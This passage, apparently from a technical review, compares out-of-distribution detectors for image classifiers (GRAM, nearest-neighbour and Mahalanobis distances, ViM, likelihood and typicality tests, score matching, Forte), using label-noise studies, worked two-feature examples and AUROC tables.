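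GRAM is therefore a class-selected score. If the predicted class changes from boxer to bullmastiff, step 2 looks up different ranges, even if nothing else changes. This is deliberate, because GRAM is meant to find images whose internal activity does not fit the predicted class. The predictions also determine which training images contribute to which ranges. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the official one, and in their tests GRAM performed almost the same whether or not the prediction was right. We can see from the formula that the predicted class enters the score, but not how much the score depends on it.

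A possible explanation is that the ranges of different classes overlap. In an invented example, a Gram entry ranges from 2 to 10 for boxers and from 3 to 11 for bullmastiffs. A value of 6 adds nothing under either class, while a value of 20 adds 1.00 for boxers and 0.82 for bullmastiffs, so it counts as abnormal either way. Simplified Hopfield Energy does not use ranges, so any difference between two class means can change the inner product.

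We can expect the ranges of different classes to overlap for two reasons. First, Sastry and Oore found that the lower layers were much more informative for detection, and these layers respond to edges and textures that occur in many classes. Second, the ranges include training images that the classifier mislabeled. If it labels some training bullmastiffs as boxers, those images widen the boxer ranges, so a test bullmastiff with the same wrong label is more likely to fit. Pooling the ranges over all classes and scoring the same images again would measure how much the choice of class matters.

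GRAM's insensitivity to the class may also explain its weakness on near OOD inputs. A detector that relies on textures shared by boxers and bullmastiffs may well accept a wolf that has them too. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, GRAM had an AUROC of 99.4% on house numbers but only 79.0% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 67.8%.

### Classifiers trained with wrong labels

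The label-noise study that introduced the split covers many more classifiers than the ImageNet study, most of them made less accurate by errors in their training labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues prepared 22 sets of training labels for images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M, a dataset of clothes from shopping websites. Four sets were clean, six contained real annotation errors, and twelve contained artificial errors at matching rates. They trained three architectures on each set with three random seeds and saved each network at two stages of training, which gave 396 classifiers. They then tested 20 post-hoc detectors on seven OOD datasets, including digits, textures, satellite images and food.

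On misclassified inputs, MSP had a median AUROC of about 50%, so it typically could not distinguish the classifier's mistakes from OOD inputs. Only four detectors, including GRAM and the Mahalanobis score, had a median of at least 60%. The other sixteen, including the energy score, had medians of at most 55%. GRAM was thus among the best detectors even though it selects a class, while the energy score did little better than chance even though it does not select one.

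For all the detectors, A_m had little or no correlation with accuracy. This suggests that the share of mistakes mattered more here than it did for the ImageNet classifiers. For example, if A_c is 92% and A_m is 50%, the identity gives an overall AUROC of 89.9% at 95% accuracy but 75.2% at 60% accuracy. MSP had the strongest correlation between accuracy and overall AUROC, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain by its high A_c and low A_m. They conclude that a more accurate classifier can improve overall AUROC without making the detector better at handling misclassified inputs.

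The two studies disagree about whether A_m changes with accuracy, and their designs differ. The label-noise study varied the training data and architecture, used mostly small images, and changed accuracy mainly by corrupting labels. The ImageNet study changed only the training method. Its higher A_m for MSP, 67.7% compared with about 50% in the label-noise study, may partly reflect its choice of OOD data, so neither figure is a general estimate for MSP.

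Wrong training labels also affected detectors that performed well on misclassified inputs. The table below compares training on clean CIFAR-10 labels with training on human labels, 40% of which were wrong. Each figure is the detector's best AUROC across all architectures, seeds and stages of training.

| Score | Clean labels | 40% wrong labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 82.5% | −8.9 |
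| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 86.3% | −7.3 |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 88.6% | −5.9 |

If wrong labels harmed detection only by making the classifier misclassify more inputs, a detector with equal A_c and A_m would not get worse. GRAM lost almost 6 points, less than MSP, probably because the labels also shape the features from which it computes its statistics. These are also GRAM's best results. It worked well with a ResNet-18, but its AUROC was often below 50% with the other two architectures, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer.

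The problem persisted in a more realistic test with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned it on half the classes in a dataset of bird species and, separately, on half the classes in a dataset of aircraft models. They used the remaining classes as OOD inputs. All 20 detectors were poor at separating misclassified inputs from the held-out classes. Randomly changing 10% or 20% of the training labels moved both A_m and the overall AUROC towards 50%.

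### Low-confidence errors and "uncertainty collapse"

Some training methods can produce accurate classifiers from badly labelled data, but accuracy alone does not ensure good OOD detection. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors and on several datasets with real ones, then froze the networks and used the energy score as their main detector. The near OOD inputs came from the other CIFAR dataset, and the far ones were house numbers, textures, scenes and handwritten digits. No OOD data influenced training, thresholds or the choice of checkpoint.

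With CIFAR-10 and a noise rate of 50%, the methods RRL and UNICON had similar accuracies (93.9% and 93.7%), but their AUROCs on far OOD inputs were 51.1% and 92.9%. Mao and colleagues attribute such differences to "uncertainty collapse", in which misclassified ID inputs with low confidence have features and scores like those of OOD inputs.

To locate the overlap, the paper divides the ID inputs by whether the classifier was right and whether the MSP was above or below its median. On average across its results, 93.2% of the misclassified inputs were in the low-confidence half. The next table shows the four ID groups for CIFAR-10 at two noise rates. "Share" is the group's percentage of the ID test set. The AUROC compares the group with far OOD inputs and is rounded to one decimal place in the paper.

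| ID group | Share, 20% noise | AUROC, 20% noise | Share, 80% noise | AUROC, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | 49.8% | not computed | 45.4% | not computed |
| Correct, low confidence | 46.2% | 0.8 | 26.1% | 0.6 |
| Misclassified, high confidence | 0.2% | 0.9 | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| Misclassified, low confidence | 3.9% | 0.5 | 23.9% | 0.5 |

The energy score separated low-confidence mistakes from OOD inputs no better than chance, but it separated confident mistakes well. This fits how the score works, because a clear but wrong match with a class still produces a large logit. The 93.2% figure is less informative because MSP is usually good at failure detection, so if a classifier makes few mistakes, most of them should fall in the lower half anyway. The proportion ranges from 63% to 95% across the seven settings for which the paper gives group sizes. In the hardest setting,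 CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, the group sizes imply an accuracy of only 32%. The seven methods reach 58% to 79% in the main results for that setting, so the group sizes can't describe those classifiers.

The identity also holds for more than two groups. Each group lowers the overall AUROC by its share multiplied by its own shortfall from 100%. At 20% noise, the low-confidence mistakes lower it by about 2 points (3.9 × 0.5), and the low-confidence inputs that the classifier labelled correctly lower it by about 9 (46.2 × 0.2). At 80% noise, the reductions are about 12 and 10 points. The mistakes overlap most with OOD inputs at both noise rates, but at 20% there are too few of them to account for most of the shortfall.

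RRL is a more extreme case. Only 6.1% of its predictions were wrong, so its mistakes could lower the AUROC by at most 6.1 points, even if they all scored below every OOD input. Its overall AUROC was 51.1%, so A_c was at most 54.4%. The score failed on correctly classified inputs, and uncertainty collapse among the mistakes cannot explain this.

DivideMix, another of the seven methods, provides better evidence that label noise affects the mistakes themselves, not just their number. Its A_m fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the classifier made fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues obtained nearly the same ranking of methods with MSP, the maximum logit and entropy as with the energy score, so the pattern does not depend on whether a score selects a class. They left a full test of distance-based detectors to future work. Most of their results come from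 single training runs, and their analysis of the cause relies mainly on CIFAR images and a small ResNet.

They also tried to reduce the overlap during training. Their method creates artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes in feature space and trains the network to give them a different energy from trusted ID inputs. Adding it to PSSCL, another of the seven methods, on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise raised the far-OOD AUROC from 92.3% to 95.9% and the accuracy from 95.6% to 96.3%. Even with the widest possible gap between A_c and A_m, the higher accuracy could explain only 0.7 points of the AUROC gain, so the separation must also have improved. The overall AUROC doesn't show whether it improved for misclassified inputs, correctly classified inputs or both. Near-OOD detection improved less consistently.

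## Scoring by position in the classifier's feature space

A detector can score an input without using the logits by comparing its features with those of all the training images, ignoring their labels. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to individual training points. A single Gaussian measures the distance from the centre of the training features, and a residual measures how far the input lies outside the directions in which those features vary. These scores use no per-class statistics, so choosing the wrong class cannot distort them. However, they all depend on features that the network learned in order to tell its classes apart.

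### The k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It works as follows:

1. It computes the features z of every training image, divides each vector by its length, and stores the result, z̄ = z / ‖z‖.
2. It does the same for the test image.
3. It finds the k-th closest stored vector, z̄₍ₖ₎, whatever its class.
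4. The score is −‖z̄ − z̄₍ₖ₎‖, so an image far from the training data scores low.

A k above 1 makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. In their study of 56 ImageNet classifiers, Krumpl and colleagues chose k from values between 50 and 1,000. Most ImageNet classes have about 1,300 training images, so even the thousandth neighbour can belong to the same class as the first.

Dividing a feature vector by its length leaves only its direction. Sun and colleagues found that this step matters a great deal. OOD images tend to have shorter feature vectors than ID images, and a short vector can lie fairly close to many others because it is short. But length can also help tell the two groups apart, and normalising discards it.

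The method also needs a lot of memory. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so storing them for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 10.5 GB at 32 bits per number. Sun and colleagues also got good results with a random 1% of the training images.

### One Gaussian for all the training features

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean. Its class-agnostic counterpart uses one mean μ and one covariance matrix Σ₀ for all the training features together:

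d₀(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ)

The score is −d₀(z), which is based on a single Gaussian. A single Gaussian seems like a poor description of a classifier's features, which usually form a separate cluster for each class. It peaks at the overall mean, where there may be no training images.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) nevertheless found that the single Gaussian detected OOD inputs about as well as the class-conditional version. In *Why Is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, they traced the method's success to directions in which the training features vary little and that hardly help classification. This suggests that the method does not work mainly by measuring confidence in a class, which was its original motivation.

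A short calculation shows why the two versions can agree so closely. The total covariance is a sum, Σ₀ = Σ_W + Σ_B. The first part describes how features vary around their class means, and the second how the class means vary around μ. For K classes, the second part covers at most K − 1 directions. A suitable change of coordinates turns Σ_W into the identity matrix and Σ_B into a diagonal matrix with entries bᵢ. If uᵢ, m_{c,i} and mᵢ are the new coordinates of the input, the mean of class c and the overall mean, the two squared distances are

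d_c = Σᵢ (uᵢ − m_{c,i})²

d₀ = Σᵢ (uᵢ − mᵢ)² / (1 + bᵢ)

At most K − 1 of the bᵢ differ from zero. In every other coordinate, all the class means equal the overall mean, so both sums contain the same term. With ten classes and 512 features, the choice of class can therefore affect at most nine of the 512 terms. A wrong choice can still matter if those terms are large, but the class hardly makes a difference for an OOD input that is unusual in many of the other directions.

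### The residual outside the principal subspace

The residual score keeps only the low-variance directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. If the columns of P are the leading ones and o is the chosen origin, the residual is

r(z) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(z − o)‖

The matrix PPᵀ projects the features onto the subspace spanned by the leading directions, so r is the length of the part of the features outside that subspace. The score is −r(z). Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual doesn't depend on where the input lies within the subspace, and it weights all the remaining directions equally. The developer has to choose how many directions to include in P.

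A flat subspace may describe the training features badly if they lie on a curved surface. Kernel PCA addresses this by transforming the features nonlinearly before projecting them. In tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, its reconstruction error was consistently among the best scores for a fine-tuned vision transformer under near, intermediate and far shifts. But some of the best variants first projected the features onto directions chosen for the predicted class, so they depended on that class.

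### An example with two features

Suppose a network has two features and eight training images. Four boxers lie at (7, −1), (7, 1), (9, −1) and (9, 1), and four bullmastiffs at (1, −1), (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). The first feature separates the breeds, and the second has the same small range for both. The overall mean is (5, 0), and the features' variances are 10 and 1. The leading direction lies along the first feature, so the residual is the absolute value of the second.

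The table gives distances for four test images, using the second-nearest neighbour. Lower values mean "more likely in-distribution".

| Input | Features | Neighbour distance | Neighbour distance, normalised | Single Gaussian | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boxer | 8, 0 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ambiguous dog | 5, 0 | 2.24 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 8, 4 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 16.9 | 4 |
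| Truck | 14, 0 | 5.10 | 0.11 | 8.1 | 0 |

The aeroplane has the same first feature as the clear boxer, so a classifier that uses only this feature can't tell them apart. All four distances reveal the difference. The truck has an exaggerated form of the feature that distinguishes boxers. It lies inside the leading subspace, so the residual misses it, and its vector points in the same direction as the boxer's, so the normalised neighbour distance misses it too. Normalising discards half the information when there are only two features, but usually much less in a network with hundreds.

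The single Gaussian detects both OOD images but gives its best possible score to the point (5, 0), where there are no training images. The ambiguous dog therefore gets a good score, but a wolf with the same features would get the same one.

### Combinations with classifier outputs and class means

Several better-known detectors combine one of these distances with information from the classifier or its classes. This can catch OOD inputs that one part misses, but it can also bring back some of the weaknesses of classifier-based scores.

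#### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the energy score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *ViM*, multiply the residual by a constant α and treat the result as the logit of an extra class. They choose α so that the average scaled residual of the training images equals their average maximum logit. The origin o comes from the weights and constants of the last layer. The softmax probability of the extra class then indicates how likely the input is to be OOD. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to using the score

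s(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) − α r(z)

ViM pools the logits and never selects a class, so a change in the predicted class need not change the score.

Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for ViM over MSP or the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. ViM did well on photographs of textures. ImageNet-OOD is a harder set, drawn from categories in a larger version of ImageNet that are outside the usual thousand. On this set, ViM improved on the Mahalanobis distance for ResNets but did about the same or worse for vision transformers.

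They also tried a simpler combination, adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. It improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on iNaturalist, a set of animal and plant photographs. Combining two scores helps only if they fail on different images, and on the harder sets they often failed on the same ones.

The size of the shift also matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, with a fine-tuned vision transformer, ViM was often in the leading group on near and far OOD inputs but not on those in between. They suggest that the logits remain reliable under small shifts and that large shifts separate the inputs clearly anyway.

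#### Nearest-neighbour guidance

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the classifier's confidence by a measure of similarity to the training data. With the energy score E as the confidence, the formula is

s(x) = E(x) · (1/k) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) cos(z, zᵢ)

The sum runs over the k training images for which E(xᵢ) cos(z, zᵢ) is largest. An input therefore scores high only if it has a high energy score and resembles training images on which the classifier was confident. The score requires no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, and computing it with the energy score does not involve selecting a class. Using MSP as the confidence instead would make the formula depend on the predicted class again.

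This detector did well in two recent comparisons. On a convolutional network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found it in the leading group more often than almost any other score, especially after they removed low-variance directions from the features. They compared OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs, so their ranking doesn't show how the detector handles the classifier's mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues tested this and found almost no difference between its performance on correctly classified and misclassified inputs. The energy score alone is among the detectors with the largest differences. Multiplying it by the similarity seems to remove most of this weakness, although the study doesn't isolate that step.

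#### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative Mahalanobis distance combines the single Gaussian with the class-conditional distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. As a score, it is

s(x) = d₀(z) − min_c d_c(z)

The input scores high if it fits one class much better than it fits the training data as a whole. Subtracting d₀ does not change which class is nearest, because d₀ is the same for every class. The score is therefore class-selected, although the selected class may differ from the one the classifier predicts.

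In the earlier calculation, every coordinate with bᵢ = 0 contributes the same term to both distances, so the subtraction cancels it. At most K − 1 directions remain, and these separate the class means. The relative distance therefore discards the directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi credited for the success of the original Mahalanobis distance.

Ren and colleagues had near-OOD inputs in mind, such as a wolf, which may be ordinary in most directions and unusual in only a few. The distance sums hundreds of terms, and random variation in the uninformative ones can hide the few that matter. Subtracting the background distance removes much of this noise, but it also removes any real evidence in those directions that the input is OOD.

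To show the effect of each combination in the example, suppose the boxer logit equals the first feature and the bullmastiff logit equals 10 minus the first feature. The training images then have an average maximum logit of 8 and an average residual of 1, so α is 8. Higher values in this table mean an image is more likely to be in-distribution.

| Input | Energy score | ViM | Nearest-neighbour guidance (k = 2) | Relative Mahalanobis |
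|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boxer | 8.00 | 8.00 | 71.6 | 0.9 |
| Ambiguous dog | 5.69 | 5.69 | 50.9 | −9.0 |
| Aeroplane | 8.00 | −24.00 | 68.0 | 0.9 |
| Truck | 14.00 | 14.00 | 125.2 | −27.9 |

ViM rejects the aeroplane because of its residual, but ranks the truck first because of its high logit. The relative Mahalanobis distance gives the truck the lowest score, but can't distinguish the aeroplane from the clear boxer because the two differ only in the direction that cancelled. Nearest-neighbour guidance lowers the aeroplane's score only slightly, partly because most vectors in this small example point in similar directions.

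On real networks, the benefit of the subtraction depends on the architecture. Li and colleagues found that the relative distance improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for ResNets on ImageNet-OOD, but barely helped or even hurt for vision transformers. The number of directions that cancel may be part of the reason. With a thousand classes, at least 1,049 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature directions cancel exactly, while none of a ViT-B/16's 768 has to. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-18 has only 512 features.

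### Information that is missing from the features

A score that ignores class still fails if the network never learned the features that set an OOD input apart. To measure how much this limits detection, Li and colleagues took the features of two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and fitted a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the OOD data it must detect, which a detector would not have in practice. When tested on new images from the same sets, the oracle still could not clearly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets.

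They treat the remaining gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. This goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because the oracle is linear. In the two-feature example, a group of wolves at (5, 0) would lie between the boxers and the bullmastiffs. Every linear score would have an AUROC of 50%, because the training images lie symmetrically on both sides of the wolves, but the unnormalised neighbour distance is larger for the wolves than for a clear boxer. A nonlinear detector could therefore beat the oracle in principle. The oracle is still a demanding standard, because it uses hundreds of features and known OOD examples, which ordinary detectors don't have.

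Larger networks only slowly narrowed the gap between the best detector and the oracle. Li and colleagues tested six detectors on twelve networks of different sizes, and the best detector remained below the oracle on all of them. The largest network, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a huge collection of internet images, still left a gap of more than 5 points on ImageNet-OOD. The detectors were MSP, maximum logit, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM. They did not include nearest neighbours, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap that detector would close.

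The earlier experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks shows the same problem in a simpler form. The network classified its three classes with 95% accuracy, so its failure to detect dogs (an AUROC of 53.7%) did not come from poor classification. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' in the two leading directions. An oracle might have found a useful difference in the other directions, but without dog images, a detector's designer would have had no reason to use them.

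Training on more categories improves detection, as we would expect if missing features are the problem. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than networks with nearly the same accuracy on the usual thousand classes. The larger dataset contains the categories that make up ImageNet-OOD, so the networks had already learned to distinguish them, and even MSP, the score used in this test, could benefit. This is good evidence that the features matter, but we can infer little from it about OOD inputs that are absent from the pretraining data.

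### Useful directions depend on the OOD inputs

Even if the features contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, a distance may give it too little weight. The Mahalanobis distance emphasizes low-variance directions, which may not be the ones that distinguish the OOD inputs the detector receives.

To measure the loss, Li and colleagues again used OOD data to help the detector. They applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle. The features in these networks therefore often contained useful information that the ordinary distance missed.

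Choosing directions to detect one kind of OOD image can make a detector worse at detecting others. For a small vision transformer, the 32 leading directions for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse. The 10-point gain is also an optimistic estimate for practical use, because the directions were chosen and tested on the same OOD data.

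This finding qualifies the case for the residual. The oracle choice keeps only the leading directions, which are the ones the residual discards. Either choice can be right, depending on the data. On the surgical images discussed earlier, the Residual score did about as well as the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that the low-variance directions contained most of the useful information. On ImageNet-OOD, much of the variation in those directions seems to be noise.

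In another experiment, Li and colleagues took the covariance matrix estimated from a ResNet-50's features for the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The resulting Gaussians described the ID features less and less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A more accurate description of the training features can therefore produce a worse detector, because it may give more weight to differences that have nothing to do with a new class.

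These experiments used the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, but the conclusion about directions also applies to the single Gaussian, because the two distances share most of their terms when there are many more features than classes. Removing the class from the formula does not show which directions will distinguish an unknown OOD input.

### Class structure in unlabelled distances

Training can also make a distance depend on class, even if the distance is computed without class labels. When a network keeps training after it has learned to classify nearly all its training images, the features of each class may cluster tightly around their mean. The class means also spread out evenly, and the weights of the last layer align with them. Researchers call this neural collapse.

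If the collapse were complete, every training image of a class would have the same features. The nearest-neighbour distance would then equal the distance to the nearest class mean, provided k is no larger than the size of the smallest class. The detector would still store no labels, but training would have grouped the features by class. A real network only approaches this state, so the nearest-neighbour distance can also reflect variation within each class.

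Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how close their networks came to neural collapse. A convolutional network trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet came fairly close. Nearest-neighbour guidance did well on this network, as did class-typical matching, which compares an input with a typical feature vector for each class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that both methods succeed because ID inputs lie close to their class means, while OOD inputs tend to fall between the means. The vision transformer, which they had fine-tuned after broad pretraining, showed much weaker collapse. The methods that did best on it were kernel PCA and GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients.

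The connection is plausible, but they did not train networks that differed only in their degree of collapse. Their convolutional and transformer networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, either of which could have changed the ranking. Still, the result shows why the best distance for one network may work poorly for another.

### Stability across training methods

Supporters of feature-space scores can reply that every detector depends on the features, but that distances depend on them more steadily. Results from Krumpl and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because the choice of training method affected distances and feature statistics less than scores that rely on particular patterns of activation. For heavily regularised networks, they recommend detectors such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

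ReAct, one of the alternatives, can fail when the network is trained differently. It caps unusually large feature values before computing an energy score, because such values are typical of OOD inputs in ordinarily trained networks. On iNaturalist images, its FPR95 was 16.75% for the ordinary ResNet-50 but 88.55% for a network trained with a modern recipe that combines several forms of regularisation. The recipe had changed the activation pattern on which ReAct depends. A smaller test with four vision transformers gave similar results, and the distance-based scores were again comparatively stable.

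The reply gives a practical reason to prefer these scores when a developer doesn't know how a network was trained, but it doesn't show that independence from the predicted class makes them stable. The three recommended detectors are more alike in what they measure than in how they treat class. Only nearest neighbours ignores class. GRAM looks up ranges for the predicted class, and the relative Mahalanobis distance selects the nearest class.

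SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank in the study even though its performance varied considerably between networks. A developer who knows that a network had ordinary training may therefore do better with a less stable detector. Krumpl and colleagues chose k for the nearest-neighbour detector using a validation set that contained OOD images. They tuned other detectors with adjustable settings in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without OOD examples might choose a less suitable k.

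More importantly, the study cannot settle the objection about missing features, because all 56 networks learned to distinguish the same thousand classes. Some first learned features without labels, but none learned to separate a different set of classes. If representing some property of an OOD image does not help distinguish these thousand classes, changing the training recipe may not help the network learn it. Scores could therefore be stable across the networks even if all of them lack the same information.

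The results for near OOD inputs fit this concern. When Krumpl and colleagues excluded those inputs, the share of variation in AUROC due to the particular pairing of network and detector rose from 21% to about a third. They explain that all the detectors perform poorly on near OOD inputs, which hides differences between them. Similar results across training methods on such inputs may therefore partly reflect similar failures.

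## Detectors built without class labels

A detector built without class labels does not rely on features trained to separate the ID classes. It may estimate how probable an image is, measure distances in the features of a general vision model, or learn to separate ID images from other images. But labels determine which differences between images a model learns to represent, so without them a detector may respond to an image's texture, style or source as strongly as to its subject.

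### Likelihood and typicality

A generative model learns a density p(x) from unlabelled ID images. Glow, for example, turns an image into a vector z through a series of invertible steps and assumes that z follows a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The log-likelihood of the image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around x. Training raises the log-likelihood of the ID images, and at test time the log-likelihood serves as the detection score.

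Likelihood can fail badly as an OOD score. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify the data a model was trained on. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 6.5% for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, which means that a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image more than nine times out of ten. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) reports 7.1% for PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and 21.0% for a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

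A Gaussian example shows how images unlike the training data can get higher likelihoods. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian over these numbers, so that log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. The squared length of a random sample averages 3,072, and about 95% of samples fall between 2,918 and 3,226. The most probable single point is the centre, a uniform grey image with a squared length of zero. Its log-likelihood is 1,536 higher than an average sample's, yet the model would practically never generate it. Images that vary less than the training images lie closer to the centre and get higher likelihoods. Images of house numbers, which tend to be smooth and low in contrast, may well get higher likelihoods for this reason.

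The typical set is the region that contains nearly all the samples. A typicality test rejects an image if its log-likelihood is far from the training average in either direction, so it would reject the grey image. Density of States Estimation extends the idea to several statistics. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two components from the formula above. The method fits a density to these statistics on the training images and rejects images with unusual combinations of values. The table gives AUROCs (in per cent) from Ganguly and colleagues for Glow models with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

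| Score | CIFAR-100 | Faces | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.0 | 91.4 | 6.5 |
| Typicality test | 54.8 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Density of States Estimation | 56.9 | 97.6 | 97.3 |

The typicality test largely corrects the failure on house numbers. It does worse on faces, whose likelihoods were already low, because it also rejects ID images with unusually high likelihoods. On CIFAR-100, all three scores are close to chance. Its images of other animals and vehicles have much the same pixel statistics as the training images, and an OOD image with an ordinary likelihood passes a typicality test.

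Another proposed correction divides the likelihood by a second model's likelihood. The second model is trained on ID images with some pixels changed at random, so statistics common to both sets of images should cancel. The original paper reported an AUROC of 93.1% on house numbers, but Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained 12.6% using the paper's code and settings.

### Gradients at several noise levels

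Score matching estimates the gradient of the log density instead of the density itself. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the detection score. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used it as follows:

1. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a training image x, which gives x̃, and train a network to output −(x̃ − x)/σ². This vector points from the noisy image back towards the original. One network learns to do this for many values of σ.
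2. They run the trained network on each training image at every noise level and record the lengths of its outputs. With ten levels, each image yields ten numbers.
3. They fit a density model to these lists of numbers, or store them for a nearest-neighbour search.
4. They compute the same numbers for a test image and reject it if they are unusual.

The second stage is needed because a long gradient does not reliably indicate an OOD input. In the Gaussian example, the gradient at x is −x, so its length is about 55 for a typical image and zero for the grey one. A rule that rejects only long gradients would accept the grey image, whereas a density model fitted to typical lengths would reject it. This makes the method a typicality test too.

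A single noise level can also miss OOD inputs. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional distribution with a large peak at 10 and a tiny one at 50. Points on the tiny peak are outliers, but the density is flat there, so the gradient is close to zero. Adding noise blurs the density. With σ = 10 the large peak still has no noticeable effect at 50, but with σ = 20 it produces a clear gradient. But that much noise makes outliers near the large peak hard to distinguish from inliers. The method therefore needs a range of noise levels, and its developers used a default range because they had no general rule for choosing one.

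The method reached an AUROC of 100.0% on two sets of ordinary photographs when house numbers were the in-distribution data. A detector trained with class labels reached 99.6% and 99.8% on the same sets, so this was an easy test.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Predicting the noise in an image amounts to estimating the gradient at that noise level, so a developer can compute the same lengths from a diffusion model. A developer can also add noise to the test image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. A model trained on dogs should restore an aeroplane badly. The amount of noise matters here too, because the model can restore almost any image if there is very little noise, and can't recover the original, even if it shows a dog, if there is too much. A model that generates better images still has this problem, and the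 comparison may still emphasise fine detail over the subject of the picture.

### Features from general vision models

A density in pixel space gives texture and background as much weight as anything else. Measuring typicality in the features of a large pretrained network may reduce this problem. The network can be self-supervised, meaning it learned from unlabeled images, for example by matching different views of the same picture. DINOv2 is a widely used self-supervised network.

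#### Forte

Forte, a method by Ganguly and colleagues, combines two self-supervised networks, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, with CLIP's image encoder, and trains none of them. CLIP learned from captions, so its features involve some verbal supervision, but Forte doesn't use the labels of the ID classes.

Forte divides the ID images into a reference set, a set that imitates test data, and a set held out for evaluation. In each network's feature space, every reference image and every test image has a radius, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within its own set. Forte then computes four statistics for each test image:

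- Precision is 1 if the image lies within the radius of at least one reference image, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference images within whose radius the image lies, divided by k (up to a constant factor).
- Recall is the share of the reference images that lie within the test image's own radius.
- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference image lies within the test image's own radius, and 0 otherwise.

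Finally, Forte fits a density model to the statistics of the imitation test set to learn which values are normal for ID images. It then flags new images with improbable values as OOD. Ganguly and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture, a kernel density estimate and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the data.

Recall and coverage depend on the other images in the test batch. The invented example below has one-dimensional features, k = 1, and reference images at 0, 1 and 3.

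| Test image | Rest of the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, at 1.5 | 2.5, 9, 9.5 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| OOD, at 9 | 1.5, 2.5, 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OOD, at 9 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The image at 9 has a small radius and looks abnormal on all four statistics when a second OOD image is nearby. If it is the only OOD image in the batch, its radius grows to 6.5 and reaches a reference image, so its recall and coverage equal those of the ID image. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage turn Forte into a comparison of two samples, but argue that this is usually no problem because benchmarks and deployed systems both supply a mixture of ID and OOD images. However, a deployed system may receive a single OOD image rather than the thousands of similar ones in a benchmark.

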